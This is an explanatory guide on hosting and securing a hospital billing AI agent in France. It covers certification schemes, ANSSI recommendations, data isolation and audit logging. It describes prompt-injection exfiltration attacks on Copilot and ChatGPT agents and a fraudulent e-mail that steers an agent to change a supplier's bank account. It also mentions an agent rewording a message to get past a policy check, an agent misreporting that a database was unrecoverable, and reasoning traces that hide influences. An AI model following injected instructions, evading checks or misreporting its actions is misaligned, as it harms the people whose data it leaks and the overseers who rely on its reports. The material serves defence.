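On 23 April 2026 the Hub chose the French cloud company Scaleway after a selection process of two and a half months. The Hub, officially the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), listed more than 350 technical requirements in its announcement and said that every bid met its needs only in part. The Hub and Scaleway still had to build some of the security options. The Hub expects to manage its own copy of the main national health database between the end of 2026 and early 2027.

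Scaleway did not have SecNumCloud qualification when it was picked to host France's Health Data Hub. Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub* reports that it held HDS certification and was seeking SecNumCloud. Mobile Europe's *Scaleway to replace Microsoft in hosting French Health Data Hub* concludes that technical criteria seem to have outweighed the missing qualification. There is little room for delay, because the SREN law requires a move to a qualified host by the end of 2026, according to Mondaq. Scaleway can't rely on the qualification that Free Pro, also part of the Iliad group, received in December, because it covers only Free Pro's own private cloud.

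In November 2019, the Hub published a study on how to leave Azure, and it says it designed its platform so that it could change hosts. The move has still taken about seven years, although much of the delay was political. A hospital that starts on an unqualified cloud and plans to move later should therefore set a date, keep its data in portable formats and test the move on a small part of the system.

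### Certificates from other countries

Providers often present foreign certificates as equivalent to the French ones, but they attest different things.

| Scheme | What it attests | Who assesses or decides | Protection against foreign law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecNumCloud 3.2 (France) | The service meets ANSSI's technical, organisational and ownership requirements | An assessment centre audits; ANSSI decides | Strong: limits on ownership, location and suppliers' access |
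| HDS (France) | The host manages health data securely in the listed activities | An accredited certification body | Partial: storage in Europe and disclosure of risks |
| C5 (Germany) | The provider's controls meet the criteria of the BSI, the German cybersecurity agency | An independent auditor | Disclosure, with no limits on ownership |
| FedRAMP (United States) | The service meets US federal security requirements for a given level of potential harm | An independent assessor audits; the US government authorises | None for a European customer |
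| Planned EU scheme | Not yet final | Not yet final | Disputed |

A C5 report is an auditor's opinion, not an approval by the BSI. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, which makes it much more useful. German law requires C5 for much of the health data that care providers and insurers process in the cloud. FedRAMP is meant to save US agencies from each assessing the same service from the beginning. C5 and FedRAMP are both good evidence of technical security, but neither replaces HDS in France or satisfies R14.

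EU countries have argued for years about whether the highest level of a common cloud certificate should require immunity from non-European law. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act includes a certification scheme inspired by SecNumCloud, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le règlement européen sur le cloud et l'IA s'inspire du SecNumCloud*. Until a final scheme exists, a hospital cannot ask a provider for the common certificate.

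Some German and EU initiatives score providers on their independence. Strubel considers such scores useful for measuring dependence but not a substitute for qualification. He argues that a provider is either subject to a foreign law or not. Because foreign law counts for only part of the total score, a provider could score well and still be fully exposed to it.

### Is this security or industrial policy?

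BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, objected in 2021 to the new requirements ANSSI was preparing for version 3.2. It argued that they could greatly increase compliance costs without improving security, and that how providers protect data matters more than where they store it. BSA is right about ordinary intruders, who can exploit a badly patched server in Paris as easily as one in Virginia, but patching does not protect data from a court order the provider must obey.

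BSA also questioned whether the rules were compatible with EU law and trade commitments. The CNIL's president took the opposite view on data protection, though her statement does not address trade law. IAPP's *ANSSI releases SecNumCloud repository update* (2022) quotes her as calling version 3.2 "compliant by design" with Schrems II, the EU court ruling that struck down an arrangement for transferring personal data to the United States.

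Strubel rejected a further charge, that sovereignty rules exist to help French companies. He told the Assemblée nationale that ANSSI does not bend its security judgements to promote French or European products. He compared this with aviation, where the officials who oversee the safety of Airbus and Boeing aircraft are separate from those who support Airbus. The best evidence for his position is S3NS, a qualified service that the French company Thales runs on Google's technology. Thales's staff can inspect the source code and test each update before installing it. Strubel also said that every qualified service contains some non-European technology.

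The ownership limits still prevent American cloud companies from qualifying under their own control, which benefits their European competitors whatever ANSSI intends. The rules can serve both purposes at once. The hospital has to decide whether foreign access to its patient files is a risk it needs to remove, and that doesn't depend on who else benefits.

Strubel concedes that European services will probably cost more, and presents the difference as an investment. The hospital should compare this extra cost with the cost of the whole project. Suppose hosting accounts for 40,000 euros of a project costing 400,000 euros a year. If qualified hosting cost 30% more, the total would rise by 12,000 euros, or 3%. That increase may be acceptable for patient files but poor value for an agent that only answers questions about visiting hours.

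The shortage of qualified services is easing. LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026) reports that OVHcloud's public cloud and Numspot's infrastructure service both obtained the qualification around the start of September 2026. A hospital that chooses an already qualified service avoids the wait for qualification. However, Strubel said that security would deteriorate quickly in every kind of cloud, including qualified ones, if Europe lost access to American software updates for long.

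### Which language models the hospital can use

SecNumCloud and HDS apply to hosting services, so neither includes a list of approved models. Which models the hospital can use depends on whether their developers have released the weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a model.

Anyone can run an open-weight model on their own machines, subject to its licence. Examples include many of Mistral's models, Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The hospital can install one on any qualified service that has suitable GPUs, or use a provider that has already done so. The French provider Cloud Temple, which published *Understanding the SREN Act in 5 minutes* (2025), offers language models on infrastructure that has both SecNumCloud qualification and HDS certification. The model developer's nationality matters less than the cloud provider's, because a model that runs entirely on the qualified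 service does not have to send anything back to its developer. The hospital still needs to test the model for errors and hidden behaviour.

The leading closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models, are available only through their developers or the developers' cloud partners. The large American clouds hold HDS certificates, so a hospital may be able to use a closed model under HDS. It has to confirm that the certificate covers the specific model service, since a provider's newest AI products may not be covered. The choice is much narrower under SecNumCloud, because a closed model qualifies only if its developer lets a qualified provider run it and the qualification covers that service. For example, S3NS uses Google's technology, but that does not by itself mean that it offers Gemini as a qualified service.

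This is a drawback because the strongest closed models usually outperform open-weight ones. But the billing agent mostly extracts amounts from invoices and matches them with orders, which does not require the strongest model. The hospital can measure the difference by running an open-weight model and a closed one on, say, 500 invented invoices. If the open-weight model makes four more mistakes and the existing checks catch them all, the better protection is probably worth the extra corrections.

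### The hospital's choice

If the hospital uses an outside host for the billing agent, the law requires HDS certification and R14 recommends SecNumCloud. The simplest way to meet both is to run an open-weight model on a service that holds both certificates. Running the agent on the hospital's own servers is a reasonable alternative if the hospital already has staff who can maintain them around the clock.

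An American-owned cloud with HDS may be lawful for an ordinary hospital, but it would depart from R14 and leave patient files exposed to American law. If the hospital chooses it anyway, perhaps because only a closed model can do the job, the director should sign a written justification that names the remaining risk and sets a date to review the decision. The hospital can also limit the data exposed by removing patients' names and treatment codes from invoices before the model receives them. Most supplier invoices contain neither, so the agent could process those on a less protected service and handle patient refunds on one with both certificates.

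## Deciding what must run inside the protected environment

A hosting certificate covers only the service and components that the auditors examined, and an agent's data seldom stays within that perimeter. The hospital could run its model on a qualified cloud and still send patient data to an uncertified company that reads scanned documents or collects error reports. It therefore has to find out everywhere the data goes before deciding what must run inside the protected environment.

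ANSSI recommends that the risk analysis map the libraries, data sources and applications linked to the model, and identify the parts that process the organisation's data (R2). The map should include users' queries and the model's answers (R7). The organisation should also document and approve every network connection between the AI system and other resources (R26).

### One request from start to finish

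Suppose a patient writes that she has paid twice for a scan and attaches a photograph of her bank statement. A clerk asks the billing agent to check the claim and, if the patient is right, to prepare a refund and a reply. The table shows how her data moves through the system.

| Where the data goes | What arrives there | How it could leave the certified service |
|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Her message and the photograph | The connector's maker relays mail through its own servers |
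| Document reader | The photograph, to turn into text | Another company runs the reader as an online service |
| Search index | Passages from billing files and old letters | An outside service converts the text into the numbers that the index searches |
| Model | The clerk's request, her message and her billing file | The model runs elsewhere, or requests overflow to another data centre at busy times |
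| Memory | A note that she paid twice | The agent's software stores its notes in its maker's cloud |
| Web search | A query about a code on the statement, perhaps with her name | The search company receives the query |
| Payment and mail tools | The refund and the reply | Both have to leave, but could go to the wrong person |
| Monitoring service | Copies of prompts and error reports | The monitoring company stores them on its own servers |
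| Support subcontractor | Whatever an engineer opens to fix a fault | The engineer's company is outside the certificate |

Only the payment and mail tools need to send her data out. The hospital can run the document reader and the index inside the certified service, switch off web search, and limit the monitoring company to timings and error codes. Support engineers can usually reproduce a fault with an invented patient.

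The index and the memory are easy to forget because they hold copies, so passages from a patient's file may survive in both after the hospital deletes the file. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents attract attackers because they gather prompts, internal documents and access keys in one place. They add that tools may operate outside the area an organisation monitors, so a faulty one could leak data without anyone noticing. The hospital should therefore compare the supplier's diagram with the connections the system opens in a test and with the supplier's list of subcontractors.

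### Where to run the model

The model's location matters most, because nearly everything the agent reads passes through the model.

If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, no outside company needs to receive the data. The hospital's own administrators, and intruders who get past its defences, could still access the data. The downloaded model can also carry an attack, since some file formats allow hidden code to run when a program loads the file. ANSSI recommends safer formats such as safetensors and wants organisations to forbid pickle, an older format with this weakness (R6).

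When a model runs in a certified cloud, the provider's systems handle the data in readable form, and the certification rules limit what the provider and its staff may do.

Using an outside service under contract exposes data the most. The provider receives every prompt, and the hospital has to rely on the provider's promises about its staff, its subcontractors and data deletion. A foreign court may also be able to order the provider to disclose the data.

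ANSSI says organisations must never include sensitive data in queries to services available to the public, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepL and Perplexity (R34). It compares sending these services a document to saving it on storage that belongs to the provider. The ban covers personal data, contractual, legal and financial data, and secrets such as passwords, along with classified and other officially protected information. ANSSI noted in 2024 that most such services collected what users sent and used it to improve their models. R34 also applies when the purpose is to create training data, so a developer may not paste in real patient letters and ask for invented ones.

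It is less clear whether R34 covers a paid business version of the same service. ANSSI's explanation concerns services open to the public, and a business contract may well forbid training on customers' data. But ANSSI bans these services because the customer does not control them and so cannot ensure confidentiality, and a contract does not change that. On a cautious reading, R34 still applies to patient files. A model hosted on a SecNumCloud service is different, because ANSSI recommends such hosting for sensitive data.

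To apply R34, Campus Cyber tells organisations to block public AI tools on their networks, train staff, and offer a similar tool internally. The internal tool is probably the most important, because a clerk with no approved way to translate a patient's letter may photograph it with a personal phone, which the hospital's filters cannot block.

### Contract terms, removed names and special hardware

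A hospital that still wants an outside model can reduce the exposure in three ways, each of which leaves a gap.

A contract can forbid training, limit storage, or both. Without a ban on training, a patient's letter could end up in the training data of a later model, which might reproduce parts of it. ANSSI calls this "regurgitation". A provider that never trains on the letters may still store them to check for abuse. If the hospital sends 200 letters a day and the provider deletes each one after 30 days, the provider holds about 6,000 at any time, which a thief could steal or a court could order it to hand over. A promise to store nothing greatly reduces the number of stored letters, but the provider's software still handles each letter in readable form, and the hospital has to trust that the provider deletes it. The terms may also vary within a service, so a promise about the model may not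 cover uploaded files.

The hospital can also remove identifying details before sending anything. A program inside the protected environment replaces the patient's name with "Patient 1", keeps a record of the replacement, and restores the name when the answer comes back. This suits the billing agent because matching a payment with a bill depends on amounts and dates. But these programs miss some details in free text. If the hospital sends 200 letters a day with five identifying details in each, and the program finds 99% of those details, ten still leave the hospital every day.

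Removing every name may not be enough to hide people's identities. In its advice on training data, ANSSI warns that attackers can re-identify people by combining anonymised data with other sources. For example, someone could recognise a 94-year-old from a particular village who had a rare operation on 3 March, even without a name.

In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Before sending any data, the hospital can check an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. This makes it much harder for a cloud administrator, or another customer on the same machine, to read patient files. The hospital still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The graphics processor also needs the same protection as the main processor. Confidential computing is better treated as an addition to qualified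 hosting than as a replacement, because the head of ANSSI has doubts about the technology.

Encryption also leaves some patterns visible. ANSSI warns that an attacker might reconstruct a model's answer from signals such as timing or energy use (R17). Campus Cyber suggests lengthening answers by a random amount, or sending tokens (the word fragments a model produces) in groups instead of one by one, but says its measures against such attacks are complex and costly. Confidential computing also will not stop the agent from sending a file to a stranger if it follows instructions in a malicious e-mail.

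### Separating the parts

Inside the protected environment, the hospital still has to keep an intruder who breaks into one component from reaching the others.

ANSSI recommends separate environments for training, deployment and production, each with its own network, servers, storage, accounts and secrets (R12). One reason is that different people usually have access to each. Developers test new code and tools in a test environment, which often makes it easier to break into than the live system. From there, an attacker could plant a backdoor in the next version of the agent or reach patient files. Even a hospital that never trains a model therefore needs a separate test environment. Campus Cyber's contributors leave roles unrestricted in experimental environments but ban business data from them, so an intruder there should find no real patient data.

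The hospital should give each environment and each tool its own credentials, so that credentials stolen from the document reader do not work on the billing software. In the PocketOS case, an agent working in a test environment found a token that also worked on live data.

Few organisations seem able to follow R12 in full. All of Campus Cyber's contributors report difficulty getting GPUs, and they say they cannot afford separate hardware for every environment. Their fallback measures include renting GPU time in the cloud and separating storage by software instead of by physical disk. These contributors include large banks and industrial companies, so a hospital is unlikely to do better. It should spend its money first on separating the live system from everything else.

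Under R16, organisations should reserve GPUs for the AI system, because data from one job can remain in a GPU's memory, where another application might read it. Several models may share a GPU if they have the same sensitivity and security requirements. Where virtual machines share the hardware, ANSSI wants either dedicated host machines or a hardware filter that restricts which memory each virtual machine can reach. A cloud provider may process many customers' requests on the same GPUs, so the hospital should ask whether it can reserve some, since a certificate alone does not show that it can.

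R28 recommends putting the whole AI system in a separate zone, to stop an attacker who takes it over from moving on to other systems. Campus Cyber divides the system further into four tiers, which at the hospital could be the clerks' screens, the agent's software, the model and the data. If the hospital can only afford containers, a lighter form of separation than virtual machines, Campus Cyber still recommends running the model in its own virtual machine, with other components calling it through a gateway.

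Outgoing connections need the same strictness as incoming ones. ANSSI asks organisations to filter, encrypt and authenticate the AI system's network traffic (R26). For example, the billing agent could be allowed to connect only to a short list of destinations, such as the bank and the hospital's mail server. This filter stops the agent from sending files to an unknown server, but not from misusing a permitted one. The agent could still e-mail a patient file through the mail server, so sending mail outside the hospital also needs human approval.

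Some agents write and run small programs, for example to add up a spreadsheet of invoices. The hospital should run these programs in a sandbox with no secrets, no access to other files and no network connection, and delete the sandbox after each task. This limits the damage if an injected instruction makes the agent run harmful code. A firewall outside the sandbox should also block connections from it, in case the code gets around the sandbox's own restrictions.

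### Working without the agent

If everything runs inside one protected environment, one failure can stop all of it. ANSSI recommends that every organisation provide a way to meet its business needs without the AI system, or at least a procedure that lets users bypass it (R15), in case the system fails or gives wrong or inconsistent answers.

Campus Cyber also recommends that the organisation plan the fallback at the design stage, simulate outages regularly, and have a way to disable the model during an incident. The business side, here the accounts office, should formally approve the procedure and the conditions for using it.

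At the hospital, four clerks could process 160 invoices a day by hand, at 40 each. If the agent normally handles 300 a day, a five-day outage would leave 5 × 140 = 700 invoices waiting. The procedure should therefore list the suppliers to pay first, such as those that deliver medicines. Clerks also need access to the supplier register and the approved orders without going through the agent, preferably from a copy that does not depend on the agent's cloud.

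The fallback must not send patient files outside the perimeter. Some software switches automatically to another model or data centre when the usual one fails, and the substitute may be outside it. Clerks with a growing backlog may also turn to a public chatbot, which R34 forbids.

R15 also makes the other measures easier to enforce. A hospital that cannot pay its suppliers without the agent will hesitate to switch it off when it behaves strangely.

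### When the agent itself sends the data out

Certified hosting and isolation protect much less against an agent that misuses its own access than against an intruder. ASD's ACSC and its partners compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, because an attacker can use the agent's legitimate access to extract data while the agent appears to function normally.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed how this can happen. Copilot is a workplace assistant that can search an organisation's e-mail and documents. An outsider could send an e-mail containing hidden instructions. Without anyone clicking on anything, Copilot read the message along with internal material, followed the instructions, and put confidential data into a web request that the attacker could read. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack evaded Microsoft's filter for injected prompts and sent the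 data out through a Microsoft address that the security rules allowed.

Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was in place by 11 June. Willison (2025) described the case that day as another example of the lethal trifecta. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Copilot had permission to read the data and a way to send it out. The researchers had not broken into Microsoft's cloud or stolen a password, so stricter hosting rules would not have prevented the leak.

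Microsoft fixed that flaw, but researchers have kept finding others. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* described SearchLeak, a flaw that could expose e-mails, files and one-time login codes after one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported a leak in a Copilot product that involved planting false entries in the assistant's memory.

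On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click, found by Cato AI Labs, where the EchoLeak team now works. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each attack began with an unread e-mail, which took effect when the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question. The data then left through a function meant for other purposes, such as loading images, creating files or running code. In the attack that ran code, the researchers got around a sandbox that Microsoft had meant to keep offline.

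Cato had reported all three flaws by 20 August, and Microsoft released the last fix almost three months later, on 15 November. Cato knows of no attack on customers. It sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in its verdict that "too little progress has been made", but the series of flaws supports that verdict.

These cases also show a limit of filtering outgoing connections. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the customer's monitoring could therefore miss it. A hospital that hosts its own agent can watch and block those connections, but it also has to find and repair flaws that a large provider would fix for all its customers at once.

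For the billing agent, the hospital can close the exits used in ReLeak by blocking remote images on the clerks' screens, stopping background software from opening links in the agent's files, and enforcing the sandbox's network block from outside the sandbox. Each new function, such as creating documents or running code, can open another exit, so the hospital should add the function to the data map and check which connections it can open before enabling it.

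## Deciding what the audit log must contain

When an agent leaks data or changes an account using access it legitimately holds, there is no break-in to investigate, and the audit log may be the only evidence of how the damage happened. The log must therefore contain enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct the event without asking the agent.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for an audit log. A model questioned a day later usually has no memory of the event unless someone supplies the records, so it writes whatever seems to fit the question. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said the deleted database could not be recovered.

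*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides the test into five questions: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also distinguishes actions that merely appear in a log from actions an auditor can recover. If the log shows only that the billing agent queried the patient database at 10:04, without the search terms or the results, an auditor can't tell whether the agent read one file or ten thousand.

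### What the agencies want recorded

In R29, ANSSI recommends logging all processing in the AI system, in particular:

- users' queries, with protection if they contain sensitive data;
- the processing of each query before it reaches the model;
- calls to plugins;
- calls for additional data, such as passages from a search index;
- the work of the output filters;
- the responses to users.

Campus Cyber also includes the user's opinion of the answer. This is useful because a clerk who marks an answer as wrong may be the first person to notice an attack.

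ANSSI wants the log to distinguish the user's query from the text the model actually received. The two differ because the software around the model reformats queries and adds to them for performance and security. At the hospital, a clerk types "Process today's invoices", and the model receives that sentence with the system prompt and, soon afterwards, the text of several e-mails. A log of only the clerk's sentence would not explain why the agent changed a supplier's bank details, and a log of only the combined text could make it look as if the clerk had asked for the change. ANSSI considers both the query and the received text crucial for handling an incident, and it wants to be able to reconstruct events fully.

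The list in R29 suits a chatbot better than an agent. A chatbot typically receives a query and returns a response, whereas an agent may call the model twenty times for one request, each time with new material from its tools. The hospital therefore has to record the model's input at every call. R29 also omits approvals and the identity under which the system acted.

The May 2026 guidance fills some of these gaps. ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to log changes to identity and privilege, exchanges between agents, the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved, its decisions and its actions. They also want tool results in a form people can read.

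The gateway already logs refused calls, and *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends also logging permission checks and changes to the agent's memory. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, and the agent rewrites the message and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log omits the refusal, an auditor cannot tell that the agent reworded the e-mail to get past the check.

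### One tool call, field by field

Neither ANSSI nor the five countries' agencies set out a complete record for a single tool call. The record below would meet their requests. It describes the call that changed supplier 4471's account number after the fraudulent invoice arrived.

| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 09:20:11 | The gateway's clock |
| Task identifier | T-2093 | The session software, when the clerk made the request |
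| Parent step | Step 4 | The session software |
| Agent identity | Billing agent 02 | The agent's cryptographic key |
| Person it acts for | Clerk C-12 | The clerk's login |
| Model and prompt version | Model release 3.1, system prompt 14 | The deployment settings |
| Source of the input | E-mail M-881, from outside, 09:14 | The session software's list of what the model had read |
| Arguments | Supplier 4471, account LT12 ... 7730 | The tool call, as the gateway parsed it |
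| Policy decision | Held for approval under rule version 7 | The gateway |
| Approver | Clerk C-31, 09:41, for this supplier and account only | The approval screen |
| Result | Success, 09:41:08 | The billing software |
| Resulting change | FR76 ... 0184 replaced by LT12 ... 7730 | The supplier register |

The agent fills in none of these fields, although the arguments come from the call it wrote. This matters most for approvals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often records its own approvals, and distinguishes a logged confirmation from a grant tied to the action's arguments. An entry that reads "approved: yes" might refer to a different account number, or the agent might have written it after misreading an e-mail. The hospital should take the approver's name and the approved values from the approval screen.

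The source of the input is the hardest field to fill. Ordinary software can list everything the model read before writing the call, but it cannot observe which sentence prompted the call. It can still search those documents for the new account number. Here the number appears only in M-881, so that e-mail is by far the most likely source. A CaMeL-style agent would identify the source with more certainty, because its interpreter labels each value with its origin.

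Some of these values don't exist yet at 09:20, so the software writes several entries and links them with a call identifier. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, describes this arrangement. One entry contains the tool's name, the arguments and the call identifier. A later entry repeats the identifier and adds the output, the time and whether an error occurred.

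*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes similar fields, along with the purpose of the call and any risk score. It says that recording and searching the links between information and the later decisions based on it takes the most resources at scale. Recording the other fields need not slow the agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway that checks each call and writes a signed record, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

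### Rebuilding the fraudulent change

Suppose the real supplier telephones the following Monday to ask why it has not received 18,400 euros. The log contains these entries:

| Step | Parent | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Tuesday, 09:16 | Clerk C-12 types "Process today's invoices" |
| 2 | 1 | 09:17 | The model receives system prompt 14 and the clerk's request, and calls the mail tool |
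| 3 | 2 | 09:17 | The mail tool returns M-881, an invoice with a request for new bank details in the small print |
| 4 | 3 | 09:19 | The model receives the text of M-881 and writes a call to change supplier 4471's account |
| 5 | 4 | 09:20 | The gateway holds the call and notifies the accounts office |
| 6 | 5 | 09:41 | Clerk C-31 approves the change; the field for the telephone check is empty |
| 7 | 6 | 09:41 | The billing software replaces the account number |

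A separate task, T-2131, paid the invoice on Friday. Its record shows that the account number came from the supplier register, which was last changed in step 7 of T-2093.

The investigator works backwards from the payment. The money went to the account in the register, and the agent put that account there on Tuesday. Clerk C-31 had approved the account number, apparently without calling the supplier. The model wrote the call straight after reading an outside e-mail that contained the number, and clerk C-12 had asked only for invoices. An outsider therefore almost certainly supplied the account, the agent carried out the request, and the approver did not make the telephone check that would have exposed the fraud, although the gateway worked as designed. The hospital can now search for other tasks that opened mail from the same sender, and for other approvals without a telephone check.

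If the log leaves out the source of the input, no entry identifies the messages and files the agent opened. The investigator can still see that the model wrote the call and that the clerk had not mentioned bank details. But the log does not show whether the new account number came from an e-mail, a tampered file in the hospital's own systems, or an error by the model, so the hospital does not know whether to look for a fraudster, an intruder or a fault.

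If the log contains that field but omits the approver instead, nobody can tell from it whether anyone authorised the change. The gateway held the call, yet the change ran, so either somebody approved it or a fault let it through. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, however many other events the log holds. The hospital should therefore check, for each gateway rule, that the log contains every field the rule uses.

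### Following a task across several agents

The records become harder to follow if the hospital divides the work among several agents. Suppose an orchestrator receives the clerk's request, asks a reading agent to open the mail, and passes the invoice details to a payment agent. The payment agent's log would show the orchestrator's instruction and a call to the billing software, but not the clerk's request or the e-mail.

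One task identifier solves much of this problem. The session software creates T-2093 when the clerk makes the request, and every agent, tool and gateway copies it into its own records, so a single search finds them all. The parent step shows which entry led to which, even when agents run at the same time or two servers' clocks disagree by a few seconds. The agents must not be able to choose the identifier, because a compromised agent could then file its actions under another clerk's task.

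The OpenClaw study shows why links between agent sessions matter. When one agent starts another, the instruction appears in the second agent's transcript under the role "user", as if a person had typed it. An investigator who reads only that transcript might blame an employee. The recorded session identifiers link the transcript to the agent that gave the instruction.

The log must also identify the person whose request started a chain of calls. Campus Cyber suggests that when one AI system calls another after a user's request, it should pass on the user's access token, which then determines what both systems may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording the whole delegation chain as it stood at the time of the call, not just the final token. If clerk C-12 changes jobs on Wednesday, the log must still show the rights C-12 had on Tuesday. Aegis currently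 records the agent that made the call but not everyone earlier in the chain.

Agents can also pass instructions to each other through memory. If the reading agent saves a note on Tuesday and the payment agent uses it on Friday, the two tasks have different identifiers. Each note should therefore include the identifier of the task that created it.

Links also tend to break when a task passes to another company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent across agents and organisations. The hospital, for example, could put T-2093 in the payment reference it sends to the bank.

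Rebuilding missing links afterwards works badly. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical marks in each agent's text. After the experimenters removed the agents' names, this method identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time. The best alternative was right about 4% of the time.

### What standard logging tools leave out

The hospital can use an existing format for all this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard that many companies use to record what their software does. Its basic record, a span, describes one operation and contains identifiers for itself, its parent span and the whole request, so it already records how operations are linked.

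OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides names for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation and the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call identifier for each tool call. The call's arguments and result are optional, as are the documents an agent retrieves and its search terms. The software should not record system prompts, users' messages or the model's output by default, because they are often large and sensitive.

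Those defaults suit engineers who want to know why a service is slow, but they record too little for an audit log. The log would show that the agent called "update supplier" at 09:20 and that the call succeeded, but not the supplier, the account number or the e-mail. The convention for tool calls also has no field for the policy decision, the approver or the person the agent acts for. The hospital has to switch on the optional fields and add its own.

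For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. The hospital can then let engineers see timings but not patients' letters. It can also avoid storing the same text repeatedly. Suppose a task calls the model ten times, and the text grows by 10 kilobytes each time, from 10 to 100. Storing the full text of every call takes 550 kilobytes, while storing each new piece once takes 100. At 300 invoices a day, that is 165 megabytes a day compared with 30.

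Monitoring systems also commonly save space by sampling, or keeping only a fraction of requests. If the hospital kept one request in ten at random, it would have a 90% chance of losing the record of the task that changed the supplier's account, so it should exempt the audit log from sampling.

The conventions may still change. Wang (2026), writing for the software vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. The hospital should record which version it uses so that an investigator next year can interpret the field names.

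### How well anyone can find the faulty step

Even when a log is complete, investigators need to be able to find the right entry. Researchers have begun to automate this search, which they call "failure attribution". *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to find as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy measures how often a method finds that step. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because the method only has to identify the responsible agent.

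*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which fields this search needs. Zhu and Pu generated 312 runs in which a group of components had to update one record. In 216 of them, a component chose a valid reference to the wrong record early on, and every later step worked correctly on that record. The hospital's fraud was similar in that the billing software correctly saved a false account number. Five models then searched for the origin of each failure.

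With the full record, the models found the exact faulty step between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. With only basic OpenTelemetry-compatible fields, they recognised nearly every failed run but found the faulty step at most 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases, they pointed to the later symptom instead. An investigator with such a log would know that the supplier's account was wrong but would probably blame the update that saved it.

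The most important field was the component's choice of reference. When Zhu and Pu hid it, step accuracy fell to zero for every model. Removing the information that linked references to actual records lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. The failures were artificial, and the OpenTelemetry view was a cautious selection of fields, so a well-configured system should do better. But the result supports recording arguments and sources as well as events.

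Real failures are harder to diagnose. Zhu and Pu also tested the models on 218 runs from TraceElephant, a collection of failures by working agent systems introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). The models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when the content was visible, and in none when it was removed. Zhu and Pu had shortened long requests, which may have hidden some evidence even when the content was visible. According to them, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports gains of up to 76.5% from traces that included what the agents received as well as what they produced. These experiments support ANSSI's request to log the text sent to the model.

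Specialised methods do better than simply asking a model. The best result in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, came from a method that first filters out irrelevant details. The hospital should still keep those details in the log and filter them out only when someone reads it, because nobody knows in advance which ones an investigation will need.

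An automated investigator may also give a wrong answer without expressing uncertainty. Zhu and Pu created pairs of runs with different causes but identical visible records, so the records could not show which cause was correct. When the records held little detail, no model gave a valid answer that named a single cause. When they held more, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named one every time in the main experiment, even when instructed to answer only if the evidence was sufficient. The hospital can use a model to suggest where to look, but a person should confirm the finding in the records before anyone disciplines clerk C-31.

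### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log this reasoning, including rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partners also advise operators to monitor internal reasoning, and recommend alerts when an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour. At the hospital, a logged line such as "the invoice asks for new bank details, so I will update them first" could save an investigator hours.

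An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is honest. Newer models may behave differently, and answering multiple-choice questions differs from tasks such as processing invoices. But an e-mail that steers an agent plays much the same role as the hint.

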